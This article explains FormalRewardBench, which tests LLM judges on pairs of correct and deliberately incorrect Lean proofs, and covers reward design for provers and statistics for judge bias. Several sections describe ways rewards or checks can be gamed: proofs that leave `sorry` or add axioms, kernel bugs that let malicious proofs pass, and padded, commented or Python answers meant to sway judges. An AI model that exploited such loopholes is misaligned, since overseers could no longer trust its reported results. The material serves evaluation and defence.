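# Testing LLM judges with deliberately incorrect Lean proofs

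## Lean proofs, reward models and LLM judges

Lean is a proof assistant, which combines a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs with a program that checks them. Because every proof either passes or fails the check, Lean is well suited to testing LLM judges, which are language models prompted or trained to evaluate answers. The tester pairs a correct proof of a theorem with a wrong proof that looks convincing, confirms with Lean that the wrong one fails, and sees which one the judge prefers. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak et al., 2026) introduced the first benchmark of this kind for Lean, with 250 such pairs.

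### A theorem in two lines

Here is a complete Lean theorem with its proof, adapted from one that Ulusan and colleagues use in their own introduction to the language:

```
theorem sum_swap (x y : Nat) : x + y = y + x := by
  rw [Nat.add_comm]
```

The first line is the statement. `sum_swap` is its name, `(x y : Nat)` introduces two natural numbers, and the part after the next colon is the claim that adding them in either order gives the same result. The word `by` opens a proof made of tactics, which are commands that transform what remains to be proved.

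At any point in a proof there are some assumptions available and some goals left over, and the two together make up the proof state. In the notation of Lean's *Tactics*, a chapter of the official textbook, the proof state at the end of the first line looks like this:

```
x y : Nat ⊢ x + y = y + x
```

The assumptions are to the left of the `⊢` sign, and the goal is to the right. Here the only assumption is that `x` and `y` are natural numbers.

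The second line contains the only tactic, `rw`, short for "rewrite". It takes an equation, finds the equation's left-hand side in the goal, and replaces it with the right-hand side. The equation here is `Nat.add_comm`, a fact already in Lean's library, which is that `a + b = b + a` for any natural numbers `a` and `b`. The tactic acts on the first match it finds, as Imperial College London's *rw* page explains. The first match here is `x + y`, so `a` is `x`, `b` is `y`, and the goal becomes `y + x = y + x`. After rewriting, `rw` also tries to prove the goal by the rule that everything equals itself. That works here and completes the proof.

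This proof establishes that addition commutes by citing the fact that addition commutes. Serious Lean proofs also rely heavily on facts that somebody else has already proved. `Nat.add_comm` comes with Lean itself. Most of the rest come from Mathlib, a volunteer-maintained library that has nearly two million lines, according to the Lean project's website. The Lean community's *Mathlib statistics* counts 220,675 theorems and 107,386 definitions. Checking a Lean proof by eye therefore requires knowing exactly what each cited fact states, and the names often differ by only a few letters. If the second line cited `Nat.mul_comm` (the same law for multiplication) instead, the proof would still look reasonable at a glance, but it would fail because `rw` needs a literal match and the goal contains no product.

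Lean's type checker makes the final decision on whether a proof is accepted. In Lean, a statement is a type, roughly as "integer" is a type in other programming languages, and a proof is an object of that type. Tactics are a convenient way to build this object, which the type checker accepts only if its type is exactly the stated theorem. According to the Lean language reference, Lean's core (the kernel) checks every proof this way and independently written programs can check it again, so a bug in a tactic should at worst cause a confusing error message and never lead to a false theorem.

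Lean's kernel is software and can have bugs. In 2026, bug-hunting AI systems found several loopholes in Lean, which its developers then fixed, and a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture turned out to depend on a bug. Lean also checks a proof only against the formal statement, so if someone translates a competition problem into Lean badly, Lean can certify a proof of the wrong theorem. Neither problem much weakens a test of LLM judges, which only have to decide whether a proof establishes the formal statement as written.

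### Training on a yes or a no

A prover is a language model trained to write Lean proofs. Much of that training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many attempts, each attempt receives a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-reward attempts more likely. For provers, the obvious source of the reward is Lean. *PhysProver* (2026), which describes a prover for physics theorems, gives the standard rule, a reward of 1 if Lean verifies the proof and 0 otherwise. The developers also assign 0 to any proof that contains `sorry`, `admit` or `apply?`. Lean accepts `sorry`, its placeholder for a missing proof, with only a warning, so without this precaution a model might receive rewards for leaving the hard part blank.

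This kind of training has worked very well. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which was trained by reinforcement learning in Lean, reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports. Language models now write Lean at research level. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis he developed with the company's model Claude.

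The weakness of the reward is that it contains so little information. A slightly longer example, adapted from Lean's textbook, shows the problem:

```
theorem sandwich (u v : Prop) (hu : u) (hv : v) : u ∧ v ∧ u := by
  apply And.intro
  exact hu
  apply And.intro
  exact hv
  exact hu
```

Here `u` and `v` are any two propositions, `hu` is a proof of `u`, `hv` is a proof of `v`, and the claim is "u and v and u". The tactic `apply And.intro` splits an "and" into two separate goals, one for each half, and `exact hu` closes a goal by giving `hu` as its proof. After the fourth tactic, only the goal `u` remains. If a prover writes `exact hv` in the last line, Lean reports an error because `hv` is a proof of `v`, not `u`. The reward is then 0, the same as for a page of random characters, even though the first four tactics were right and the fifth was wrong by one letter.

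Researchers call this sparse credit assignment: the reward arrives once, at the end, and carries no information about which steps deserve credit. It gets worse on hard problems because of the way the usual training methods work. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method in most of the work discussed here, has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares the attempts with each other. Attempt $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

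$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and the denominator is its standard deviation. (In practice there is also a tiny constant to prevent division by zero.) The advantage determines how strongly training pushes the model towards that attempt or away from it. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the successful one gets about +2.6 and each failure about −0.4. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. One of the eight failures may have been a single letter away from a proof, and the training procedure has no means of telling it from the other seven.

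How often does this happen? *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the formula. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, a group of $G$ attempts contains both successes and failures with probability $1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$. With eight attempts and a problem that the model solves half the time, that comes to more than 99%. For a problem that it solves one time in a hundred, it is about 8%, so the model wastes roughly twelve groups out of thirteen. Some problems are out of reach altogether. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026), a small language model failed all 64 of its attempts at 147 out of 2,000 competition problems, and those problems contributed next to nothing to its training. (That was ordinary mathematics without Lean, but the arithmetic of all-zero groups is the same.)

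When a proof fails, Lean reports where it broke and prints an error message. Li, Tian and Wang (2026) point out in *Compile to Compress* that developers of provers often reduce this output to pass or fail, or feed it back to the model as plain text. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) use the location of the error to score each tactic. Every tactic in a successful proof scores 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error score −0.05, and those from the first error onwards score −0.1. Kim and Yun add these scores to the usual whole-proof reward. The near miss above would then score slightly higher than the random characters.

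The gains were modest. Before this training, one prover with 7 billion parameters solved 56.7% of the test problems in miniF2F, a standard collection of competition problems, with 64 attempts at each. Training on the whole-proof reward alone added 1.2 percentage points, and adding the tactic scores brought the gain to 2.5 points. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, the same prover's score with 64 attempts did not improve.

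This approach also has a limit that tuning can't remove. Lean accepts a tactic if the step is legitimate, whether or not it helps. In an example from Lean's textbook, the goal is `2 + 3 = 5`, which is trivial, and the tactic `generalize 3 = x` replaces the 3 with an arbitrary number. Lean accepts this, but the goal is now `2 + x = 5` for any `x`, which is false, so no further tactic can prove it. Kim and Yun's scheme would give this step −0.05, the same score as a useful step in a failed proof.

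### What a reward model adds

Researchers therefore need something besides Lean to score how promising a failed proof was. The usual candidate is a reward model, a model that scores or ranks outputs to guide the training of other models or help choose among their outputs. Reward models predate their use in formal mathematics. Chatbot developers rely on them because there is no mechanical test for which answer people would prefer.

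Ji, Tan and colleagues (2026) want reward models that can evaluate intermediate steps of Lean proofs. Their paper, *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification*, contrasts two designs. One adds a component that outputs a number (a "value head") to a language model, which gives finely graded scores but alters the model's normal text interface. The other, a generative reward model, writes out its reasons before it gives a verdict. An LLM judge can be simpler still, such as an off-the-shelf language model prompted to name the better of two proofs. Any of these can supply rewards, and the distinction between "reward model" and "LLM judge" is mostly one of role, since a judge becomes a reward model when someone uses its verdicts for training or selection.

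Li and colleagues trained a value model to compare failed proofs. Their prover repairs its own failed attempts on a limited budget, and the value model chooses which attempt to work on next or whether to start afresh. It was trained on comparisons. Later attempts rank above earlier ones in a chain of repairs that ended in a valid proof, and starting afresh ranks above any failed attempt that never led to one. Lean's verdict doesn't rank failed proofs in this way. However, the value model receives Lean's error message along with the failed proof, so it doesn't have to detect that the proof is wrong.

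Speed is another reason to use a learned model, since checking thousands of proofs with Lean takes time. In *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026), a prover whose rewards came partly from a learned model's predictions of Lean's verdicts did almost exactly as well as one whose rewards came from Lean alone.

### FormalRewardBench

The direct way to compare two reward models for Lean proofs is to train a prover with each and compare the provers, but this requires two large training runs. *RewardBench*, a widely used test of reward models for chatbots, takes less compute. It consists of prompts that each come with a preferred and a rejected answer, and a reward model does well if it ranks the preferred one higher. FormalRewardBench applies this idea to Lean. It is by Zeynel Ulusan, Burak Akbudak, Can Erer and Gözde Gül Şahin, who work mainly at Koç University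 and Boğaziçi University in Istanbul. Their laboratory, GGLab (2026), announced the paper on 12 May 2026.

The theorems come from miniF2F, a set of 488 problems. *MiniF2F* (2021) introduced them as statements that people had translated by hand into several proof assistants, ranging from school exercises to olympiad problems. *Reviving DSP for Advanced Theorem Proving in the Era of Reasoning Models* (2025) describes half of the problems as being for validation and half for testing, with sources that include the American competitions AMC and AIME and the International Mathematical Olympiad. MiniF2F is nearly saturated as a test of proving. *VeriBench-FTP* cites many provers' almost perfect scores on it as one reason for creating a newer benchmark. This is an advantage for testing judges, because correct proofs are easy to obtain.

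Each of the 250 items is a preference pair, that is, a correct and an incorrect proof of the same theorem, of which the judge should prefer the correct one. Ulusan and colleagues produced the incorrect proofs in five ways, with 50 pairs for each:

- Minimal single-point edits change one small thing in a correct proof, such as a variable or the name of a cited fact.
- Natural-language justification adds comments to a failed proof that explain it as though it worked.
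- Verbose padding produces a long, elaborate proof with many intermediate steps that nevertheless fails.
- Forced mistakes imitate the errors that provers typically make, such as using the wrong assumption or misapplying a tactic.
- Python code injection puts a Python program where the Lean proof should be.

The judge either scores the two proofs separately or sees them side by side and picks one.

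FormalRewardBench doesn't quite test what researchers want reward models to do. They want reward models because Lean cannot rank failed attempts, but every pair in the benchmark contains one success and one failure, which Lean can already tell apart. A judge could score well and still be useless at telling a near miss from a hopeless attempt. A low score is more informative, at least for a judge that has to work from the proof text alone, because if it can't tell a finished proof from a broken one, there is little reason to trust its opinion on which of two broken proofs came closer. Ulusan and colleagues leave open whether a reward model that does better on their benchmark would also train a better prover.

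The pairs can more directly test how a judge arrives at its preferences. It may verify the proof, so that its verdict depends on whether each step follows, or it may respond to surface features such as length, comments and style, which can change without affecting the proof's correctness. There is good reason to suspect that judges respond to surface features, because earlier research cited by Ulusan and colleagues found that LLM judges tend to favour longer and more detailed answers whether or not they are right. Three of the five error types appeal to such preferences, namely for explanation, for length, and for Python, which is very common in the text these models train on.

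In ordinary mathematical prose it is hard to separate the two. Human graders have to decide which proofs are correct, but they make mistakes and disagree, and a polished but faulty argument may fool them as easily as it fools the judge. Lean removes that difficulty. For four of the five error types, Ulusan and colleagues ran the type checker on both proofs in each pair and kept only pairs in which the correct proof passed and the incorrect one failed. (They skipped this step for the Python programs, which are not Lean code.) Lean also ignores comments, so a benchmark designer can add ten lines of confident explanation to a broken proof and rerun the checker to confirm that the proof is no more correct than before.

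## What makes a formal proof wrong but plausible

A benchmark built from wrong proofs needs a definition of "wrong" that Lean can check. The obvious definition is that a proof is incorrect if Lean's type checker does not accept it as a proof of a given theorem statement, using fixed versions of Lean and the imported libraries. The versions must be fixed because names and tactics change between releases, so a proof that compiled last year may fail today even if its mathematics is correct.

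This definition takes in more than mathematical mistakes. Here are four versions of the proof of `sum_swap`, the theorem from the previous section that `x + y = y + x`:

| Proof after `by` | Does it parse? | Lean's verdict | The mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rw [Nat.add_comm]` | yes | accepted | right |
| `rw [Nat.add_comm` | no | rejected | right, but a bracket is missing |
| `rw [Nat.mul_comm]` | yes | rejected | wrong (a law about products) |
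| `rw [Nat.add_comm]` then `rfl` | yes | rejected | right |

The version with the extra `rfl` fails because `rw` has already closed the goal. The tactic `rfl` proves that a thing equals itself, and Lean reports an error if no goal is left for it to prove. The argument is still mathematically correct. The mistake is also realistic. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of Lean tools that includes one for repairing AI-written drafts, and one of its standard repairs is to delete everything after the point where no goals remain. The LeanPRM project also found that many of the steps Lean rejects are mathematically sound.

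Barring bugs, Lean always rejects a false argument if the false claim is in the code and not just in a comment, because every intermediate claim needs its own proof.

A valid proof of a badly stated theorem counts as correct. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means, and the judge of a preference pair assesses only whether the proof is valid.

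In FormalRewardBench, "incorrect" mostly means that a proof parses but Lean rejects it. A judge that would approve the proof with the extra `rfl` has assessed the mathematics correctly but could still lose the point.

### How FormalRewardBench makes its wrong proofs

Ulusan and colleagues set three criteria for an incorrect proof: it has to parse as Lean code, its error shouldn't be obvious, as an undefined variable would be, and the mistake should resemble the ones that language models make. The Python programs fail the first criterion by design, so they test whether the judge notices that the answer is in the wrong language.

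The correct proofs come from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, the strongest open-source prover when Ulusan and colleagues collected their data. Claude Opus 4.5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic that is also one of the judges under test, did the writing for all five error types. The reason for choosing a general model was to avoid tying the errors to the habits of any one prover. What Claude received depended on the type:

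- For minimal edits, it received a correct proof and had to change one small thing.
- For natural-language justification, it received a failed attempt by a prover from the DeepSeek-Prover or Gödel-Prover family and had to add comments.
- For forced mistakes and verbose proofs, it received only the theorem and had to write a proof.
- For Python injection, it received the theorem and had to write a program.

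Ulusan and colleagues based the list of forced mistakes on real failures. They had Claude compare correct and incorrect proofs by the two prover families and sort the errors. Frequent errors included misapplying tactics, choosing the wrong assumption, and applying library facts to the wrong terms.

Claude wrote three candidate proofs for each theorem and error type, and three filters then screened them. The parsing filter removed anything that wasn't valid Lean syntax. The rejection filter removed any candidate that the type checker accepted. The triviality filter used the error message to discard proofs with superficial errors, such as "unexpected token", and keep those with errors such as "type mismatch". Ulusan and colleagues then drew 50 pairs at random for each error type from those that remained.

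The paper is unclear about which types of proof were checked in Lean, because its main text and appendix number the five types in different orders. The main text lists types one to four as checked, but in its own order type three is Python, which the same passage exempts, and type five is the verbose proofs, which would then be left unchecked. Ulusan and colleagues almost certainly meant the appendix's order, in which Python is last and types one to four are the four written in Lean.

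Lean's check matters most for the verbose proofs. The prompts for minimal edits and forced mistakes include an instruction to write a wrong proof, but the prompt for verbose proofs includes only an instruction to write a long, complex proof with many sophisticated steps. Claude could easily have written a long proof that works, so Lean's rejection is the only basis for calling these proofs incorrect.

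The filters are weaker on plausibility. An error message shows what kind of mistake Lean found, but it is a poor guide to how hard the mistake is to see. "Type mismatch" covers both a subtle confusion between integers and natural numbers and the use of `exact hv` where the goal is plainly `u`. A proof that cites a nonexistent library fact may look convincing to anyone who doesn't know Mathlib thoroughly, but Lean reports an unknown name, much as it does for an undefined variable.

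Ulusan and colleagues inspected 50 pairs by hand, ten of each type, to check that the wrong proofs were believable, realistic and hard to fault without understanding the proof. They don't report how many passed. Ten per type is also a small sample. If five of a type's 50 pairs were defective, a random ten would miss all five about 31% of the time. They acknowledge that some pairs may contain unintended artifacts.

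### A "wrong" proof that should compile

The paper's appendix illustrates each error type with a toy example. This is the one for verbose proofs, with the theorem and its variable renamed:

```
theorem add_zero_toy (k : Nat) : k + 0 = k := by
  have h1 : k + 0 = 0 + k := by rw [Nat.add_comm]
  have h2 : 0 + k = k := by rw [Nat.zero_add]
  linarith
```

The tactic `have` states an intermediate fact and proves it. Here `h1` swaps the two terms and `h2` removes the zero, and both steps are fine. The last line calls `linarith`, a tactic from Mathlib for linear equations and inequalities. According to a comment in the paper, this line is the error because `linarith` can't close the goal and `exact h2` is needed instead.

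Mathlib's own documentation points the other way. To prove an inequality, `linarith` assumes the opposite and looks for a contradiction. To prove an equality, it splits the goal into two inequalities and runs twice. Natural numbers are no obstacle, because the tactic first converts inequalities about them into inequalities about integers. In this example the two halves are `k + 0 ≤ k` and `k + 0 ≥ k`. For the first half, `linarith` assumes that `k + 0 > k` and moves everything to one side, which gives

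$$k - (k + 0) < 0.$$

The left side simplifies to 0, so the assumption becomes 0 < 0, a contradiction. The second half works the same way. The tactic doesn't need `h1` or `h2`, so the "wrong" proof should compile with Mathlib imported.

The suggested correction should fail. `h2` proves `0 + k = k`, but the goal is `k + 0 = k`. Lean defines addition by recursion on the second number, so it can simplify `k + 0` to `k` by calculation alone, but proving `0 + k = k` requires induction. The type checker therefore treats the two statements as different, and `exact h2` gives a type mismatch. Replacing the last line with `exact h1.trans h2`, which chains the two facts, would work.

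The comment gets both verdicts backwards, on a theorem about adding zero. The example is an illustration. There is no sign that it is in the dataset, and the rejection filter would have removed it. But it shows why the labels in such a benchmark have to come from running Lean, because Ulusan and colleagues know the subject well and still published a plausible but wrong explanation of why a proof fails.

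Even a judge that gets every mathematical question in a proof right also needs to know a lot about tactics. `linarith` runs a search, and a line that calls it is correct only if the search succeeds. According to Mathlib's documentation, the tactic is not complete for integers and natural numbers, meaning that it fails on some true goals. For example, no integer $x$ satisfies $2x = 1$, but `linarith` can't derive a contradiction from that equation because it allows fractional values of $x$, and $x = 1/2$ is a solution. A proof that relied on `linarith` here would be incorrect even though the claim is true.

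### When Lean accepts too much

The other proof in each pair is supposed to be correct, but a file can compile without errors and still not prove the intended theorem. It may contain `sorry`. It may declare a new axiom, such as `axiom cheat (x y : Nat) : x + y = y + x`, and then "prove" the theorem by citing it. It may also restate the theorem with an extra assumption that makes it easy. Lean compiles all of these, with at most a warning, because each has legitimate uses.

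The Lean Language Reference describes increasingly strict checks and recommends using more of them the less one trusts the author. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, which exposes added axioms and any `sorry`, even in an earlier result. The tool lean4checker rechecks the stored proofs with the kernel. The strictest option, comparator, takes the theorem statement from a separate trusted file, builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, and checks that it proves the trusted statement.

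Xin and colleagues built a faster checker along these lines. It rejects placeholders, axioms other than Lean's three standard ones, statements that differ from the trusted version, and code marked "unsafe", which can bypass the kernel. To save time, it doesn't recheck the whole environment, so someone could deliberately fool it. They compared it with comparator on 1,000 real requests. Comparator ran out of time on 62, and the two tools agreed on the other 938. The median check took about one second, against 96 seconds for comparator, so strict checking takes very little time for ordinary AI-written proofs.

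Skipping it has caused problems with the prover family that supplies FormalRewardBench's correct proofs. Before Lean 4.20, a bug involving `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library for a fact that fits the goal, could make Lean report success for a theorem the kernel had never checked. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, traced at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to this bug, including one for a miniF2F problem. The bug is a good reason for PhysProver's rule against `apply?`.

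The kernel bugs that Lean's developers fixed in 2026 include two that let a malicious program get any theorem accepted. *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* and *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* in the Lean Language Reference describe them, and comparator did not protect against the second. Nobody would trigger these bugs by accident while writing an ordinary proof.

All these loopholes get bad proofs accepted, so in a preference pair they can make only the "correct" label wrong. Ulusan and colleagues report that every correct proof passed the type checker, but they don't mention checking for placeholders or axioms. The risk is probably small, since a strong prover wrote these proofs and the problems come from competitions, but listing the axioms used in 250 proofs would be easy and would remove most of it.

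### Badly stated theorems

Many Lean statements don't capture the problem they came from, and no checker can determine whether one does. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks over 13 versions of five popular Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, and in 398 cases they produced a machine-checkable certificate that something was wrong, such as a counterexample to the theorem. These counts are not error rates, because many of the versions overlap and most warnings are only grounds for a closer look. ProverBench, a set of 325 problems, accounts for 208 of the 398 certified cases, mostly because of added axioms.

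One defective problem in the FormalMath benchmark is false only because of how Lean subtracts natural numbers. The original problem claims that the set of numbers of the form $a^2 + 1$ is a proper subset of those of the form $b^2 - 4b + 5$, where $a$ and $b$ are positive whole numbers. This is true, because $b^2 - 4b + 5 = (b-2)^2 + 1$. The Lean version uses natural numbers throughout, and subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so `3 - 5` is `0`. For $b$ from 1 to 4, `b^2 - 4 * b` is then 0 and the whole expression is 5. The second set now has no number smaller than 5, but the first still contains 2 (when $a = 1$), so the theorem is false and no prover can prove it.

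In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) checked by hand the problems in miniF2F, the source of FormalRewardBench's theorems. For more than half of them, the Lean statement didn't match the English one. Sixteen Lean statements were unprovable because of errors such as a missing bracket or the wrong Mathlib function. More often, the Lean version was too easy. One olympiad problem is to find $f(4, 1981)$, where $f$ is defined recursively, but the Lean version only requires a formula that relates each value $f(4, y+1)$ to the one before it. After Ospanov and colleagues corrected more than 300 Lean statements, provers did worse. Goedel-V2's score on the test half fell from 82.0% to 74.2% on the simpler of their two corrected versions.

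The automatic checks find different numbers of defects in different versions of miniF2F. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found 13 certified defects in an early Lean 4 version, eight in each of the two corrected versions by Ospanov and colleagues, and none in a version released by the AI company Harmonic. They also complain that papers often don't specify which version they used. The FormalRewardBench paper names miniF2F but not the version.

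Both audits also tested whether an LLM judge could find these defects. On 92 problems for which Ammanamanchi and colleagues already had labels, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors in the statements, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real. Ospanov and colleagues instead found that their judge approved too much when a model translated miniF2F problems into Lean with up to 128 attempts at each. The judge approved the translations of 97.5% of the test problems, whereas Lean experts approved 62.7%. With a single attempt per problem, the judge was slightly stricter than the experts (49.6% against 55.3%), so at least part of the gap probably comes from giving the judge up to 128 chances to wrongly approve a translation. Nobody could settle the disagreements in either audit by running a program.

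Flawed theorem statements do limited damage to preference pairs, because each pair in FormalRewardBench needs a proof that Lean accepts, which keeps unprovable theorems out. Theorems that are too easy can still get in, and so can theorems whose assumptions contradict each other, from which anything follows. An early version of a problem in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, had this second flaw. It concerned an infinite repeating word and assumed that no number smaller than $N$ was a period of the word. Zero is smaller than $N$, and shifting a word by zero places leaves it unchanged, so the assumption could never hold. A prover could use this contradiction to prove the theorem without doing any combinatorics. In a preference pair, that short, suspicious-looking proof would be the correct one, and a judge that preferred an incorrect but serious attempt at the intended problem would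 be marked wrong.

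## How scores separate verification, guessing and surface preference

Lean determines which proof in a preference pair is correct, but not why a judge picked the other one. A judge that gets credit for 25% of the pairs could be flipping a coin. It could also be finding a quarter of the errors and otherwise picking whichever proof comes first, or whichever looks better. The score alone doesn't distinguish these cases. As a reward model, a judge that guesses at random would add noise to a prover's training, whereas one that favors better-looking proofs would teach the prover to write proofs that look good but are wrong.

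### What the verdict depends on

The proof of the earlier theorem `sandwich` ends with `exact hu`. Changing this to `exact hv` breaks the last step but barely changes how the proof looks, so a judge that verifies each step will change its verdict. Adding a comment above the line doesn't affect whether Lean accepts the proof, so the same judge will keep its verdict. A judge that responds only to surface features, such as comments, length or style, will do the opposite. A guesser responds to neither change, because its verdict is random or depends on something outside the proofs, such as which one comes first.

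Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, define surface judgement formally, under the name "distracted evaluation". Let $R(y \mid x, p)$ be the judge's rating of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ under a criterion $p$, and let $y_f$ be the same response with an added feature $f$ that is irrelevant to $p$. The judge is distracted if

$$R(y \mid x, p) \neq R(y_f \mid x, p).$$

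For Lean, $x$ is the theorem, $y$ is the proof, and $p$ is whether the proof establishes the theorem. The definition works only if adding $f$ leaves the quality unchanged, and Lean's type checker can confirm this.

Real judges probably mix these behaviours. A judge might check a three-line proof step by step but rely on appearance when it loses track of a long one, so an evaluation should estimate how often it does each.

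High scores can also be misleading. In FormalRewardBench's forced-mistake and verbose pairs, the two proofs come from different models, so a judge that prefers DeepSeek-Prover's style could pick the correct proof without checking the steps.

### Discrimination and readiness to accept

It helps to start with a judge that simply accepts or rejects one proof at a time. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct proofs it accepts, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of incorrect proofs it accepts. Statisticians call the difference Youden's index:

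$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

$J$ measures discrimination, the ability to tell correct proofs from incorrect ones. A perfect judge has $J = 1$, while a judge that accepts everything, rejects everything or decides at random has $J = 0$.

A judge's readiness to accept answers is separate from its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, which $J$ measures. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, describes a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones, and a reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. $J$ is therefore 0.838 − 0.336 = 0.50 for the language model and 0.608 − 0.020 = 0.59 for the reward model. The two models discriminate about equally well, although on different tests, but the language model is more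 lenient. The survey finds that language models used as judges usually lean towards accepting.

A single accuracy figure mixes the two properties, as Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Accuracy*. If 90% of answers are right, a rater who accepts everything is 90% accurate, an example from *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026). Signal detection theory separates the properties by treating a judge as having some amount of evidence and a threshold for acting on it. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

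$$d' = z(H) - z(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(z(H) + z(FA)\bigr)$$

Here $H$ is the hit rate, $FA$ is the false-alarm rate, and $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. If a hit means accepting a correct proof and a false alarm means accepting an incorrect one, $d'$ measures how well the judge tells correct proofs from incorrect ones, and $c$ measures how strict it is.

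For example, a lenient judge might accept 90% of correct proofs and 60% of incorrect ones, while a strict judge accepts 40% and 10%. Both have a $d'$ of about 1.03, but $c$ is −0.77 for the lenient judge and +0.77 for the strict one. On a collection in which nine proofs out of ten are correct, the lenient judge is 85% accurate and the strict judge 45%. Preference pairs remove this distortion because exactly half of their proofs are correct.

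### Scoring the proofs separately

In pointwise scoring, the judge scores each proof alone, and Ulusan and colleagues count a pair as passed if

$$r(T, P_{\text{correct}}) > r(T, P_{\text{incorrect}}),$$

where $T$ is the theorem and $r$ is the score. The inequality is strict, so a tie is a failure.

A judge's readiness to accept proofs can still affect the result. Suppose the only scores are "accept" and "reject", and the judge's mistakes on the two proofs are independent. The lenient judge then passes 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of pairs, and so does the strict one. But an extremely lenient judge with the same $d'$ that accepts 99% of correct proofs and about 90% of incorrect ones passes only about 10% of pairs. Most of its pairs are ties because it accepts both proofs.

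The chance level also depends on the scale. If a judge picks at random among $k$ equally likely scores, the two proofs tie with probability $1/k$, and the correct one comes out ahead in half of the remaining cases:

$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1 - 1/k}{2}$$

A judge that picks scores uniformly at random would pass 25% of pairs with two possible scores, 40% with five, 45% with ten and 49.5% with a hundred. Judges rarely use a scale evenly, which lowers the pass rate further. A judge that randomly gives 9 out of 10 to 80% of proofs and 8 out of 10 to the rest would tie on 68% of pairs and pass 16%. A judge that always gives the same score passes none. Ulusan and colleagues don't specify their scale, so a pointwise score below 50% isn't evidence that a judge prefers wrong proofs.

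Reporting losses, where the incorrect proof scores strictly higher, would solve much of this. A random judge wins and loses equally often on any scale, so the difference is zero. With accept-or-reject scores, wins minus losses is exactly $J$. The lenient judge wins 36% of pairs and loses 6%, a difference of 30 points, which matches 0.9 − 0.6.

A judge that gives two answers the same score may still be able to tell which is better. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score chatbot answers from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct values, and two thirds of comparisons between similar answers were ties. When GPT-5 was instead shown pairs of answers side by side, it picked the better one in 78.5% of the 3,662 pairs that it had scored equally although one answer was better.

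### Scoring the proofs side by side

Pairwise scoring forces a choice, so general leniency no longer matters, but position bias, a tendency to favour the answer in a particular position, does. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, showed 21 judges every pair in both orders and measured this bias as the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts for the first answer. On a set of chatbot conversations, it ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. They also point out that a judge that always picks the first answer is perfectly repeatable, so repeatability does not prove quality.

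The bias can run the other way, and it varies by task. In *BayesJudge* (2026), the order of two summaries affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict in 908 cases. It picked whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in one. Norman and colleagues found a bias of just 4.1 points for the same model.

The usual remedy is to show each pair in both orders and give credit only if the judge is right both times. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) describes this as standard practice, and Ulusan and colleagues do the same:

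$$\text{Correct}_{\text{cons}} = \text{Correct} \wedge \text{Correct}_{\text{swapped}}$$

Position-consistent accuracy is the average over all pairs. A judge that flips a coin each time scores ½ × ½ = 25%, because it must be right in both orders. A judge that always picks the first proof scores 0%, though *JudgeSense* (2026) notes that it would score 50% if the two orders were averaged. Scoring rules also differ between benchmarks. *JudgeBench* (2024) gives credit for one correct verdict and one tie, which changes the chance level.

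Ulusan and colleagues conclude that most of their models perform at or below the random baseline. The pairwise results support this if the baseline is 50%, but 17 of the 26 models score above 25%. Scoring above 25% doesn't prove that a judge can tell correct proofs from incorrect ones, because a judge with a consistent but irrelevant preference, such as for proofs with more letter e's, would pick the same proof in both orders and be right about half the time.

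Landesberg's result suggests that pairwise scoring brings out real differences that coarse pointwise scores hide, but Tripathi and colleagues found that it also brings out irrelevant ones. When they rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering, pairwise preferences flipped in about 35% of cases, compared with 9% for pointwise scores. Both findings make sense if a side-by-side comparison magnifies whatever difference the judge notices. A judge that does much worse pairwise than pointwise might therefore have position bias or a surface preference that appears only in direct comparison.

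### Four possible outcomes

Showing a pair in both orders has four possible outcomes, and their shares add up to 100%:

- A: the judge is right in both orders.
- F: it is right only when the correct proof comes first.
- S: it is right only when the correct proof comes second.
- W: it is wrong in both orders.

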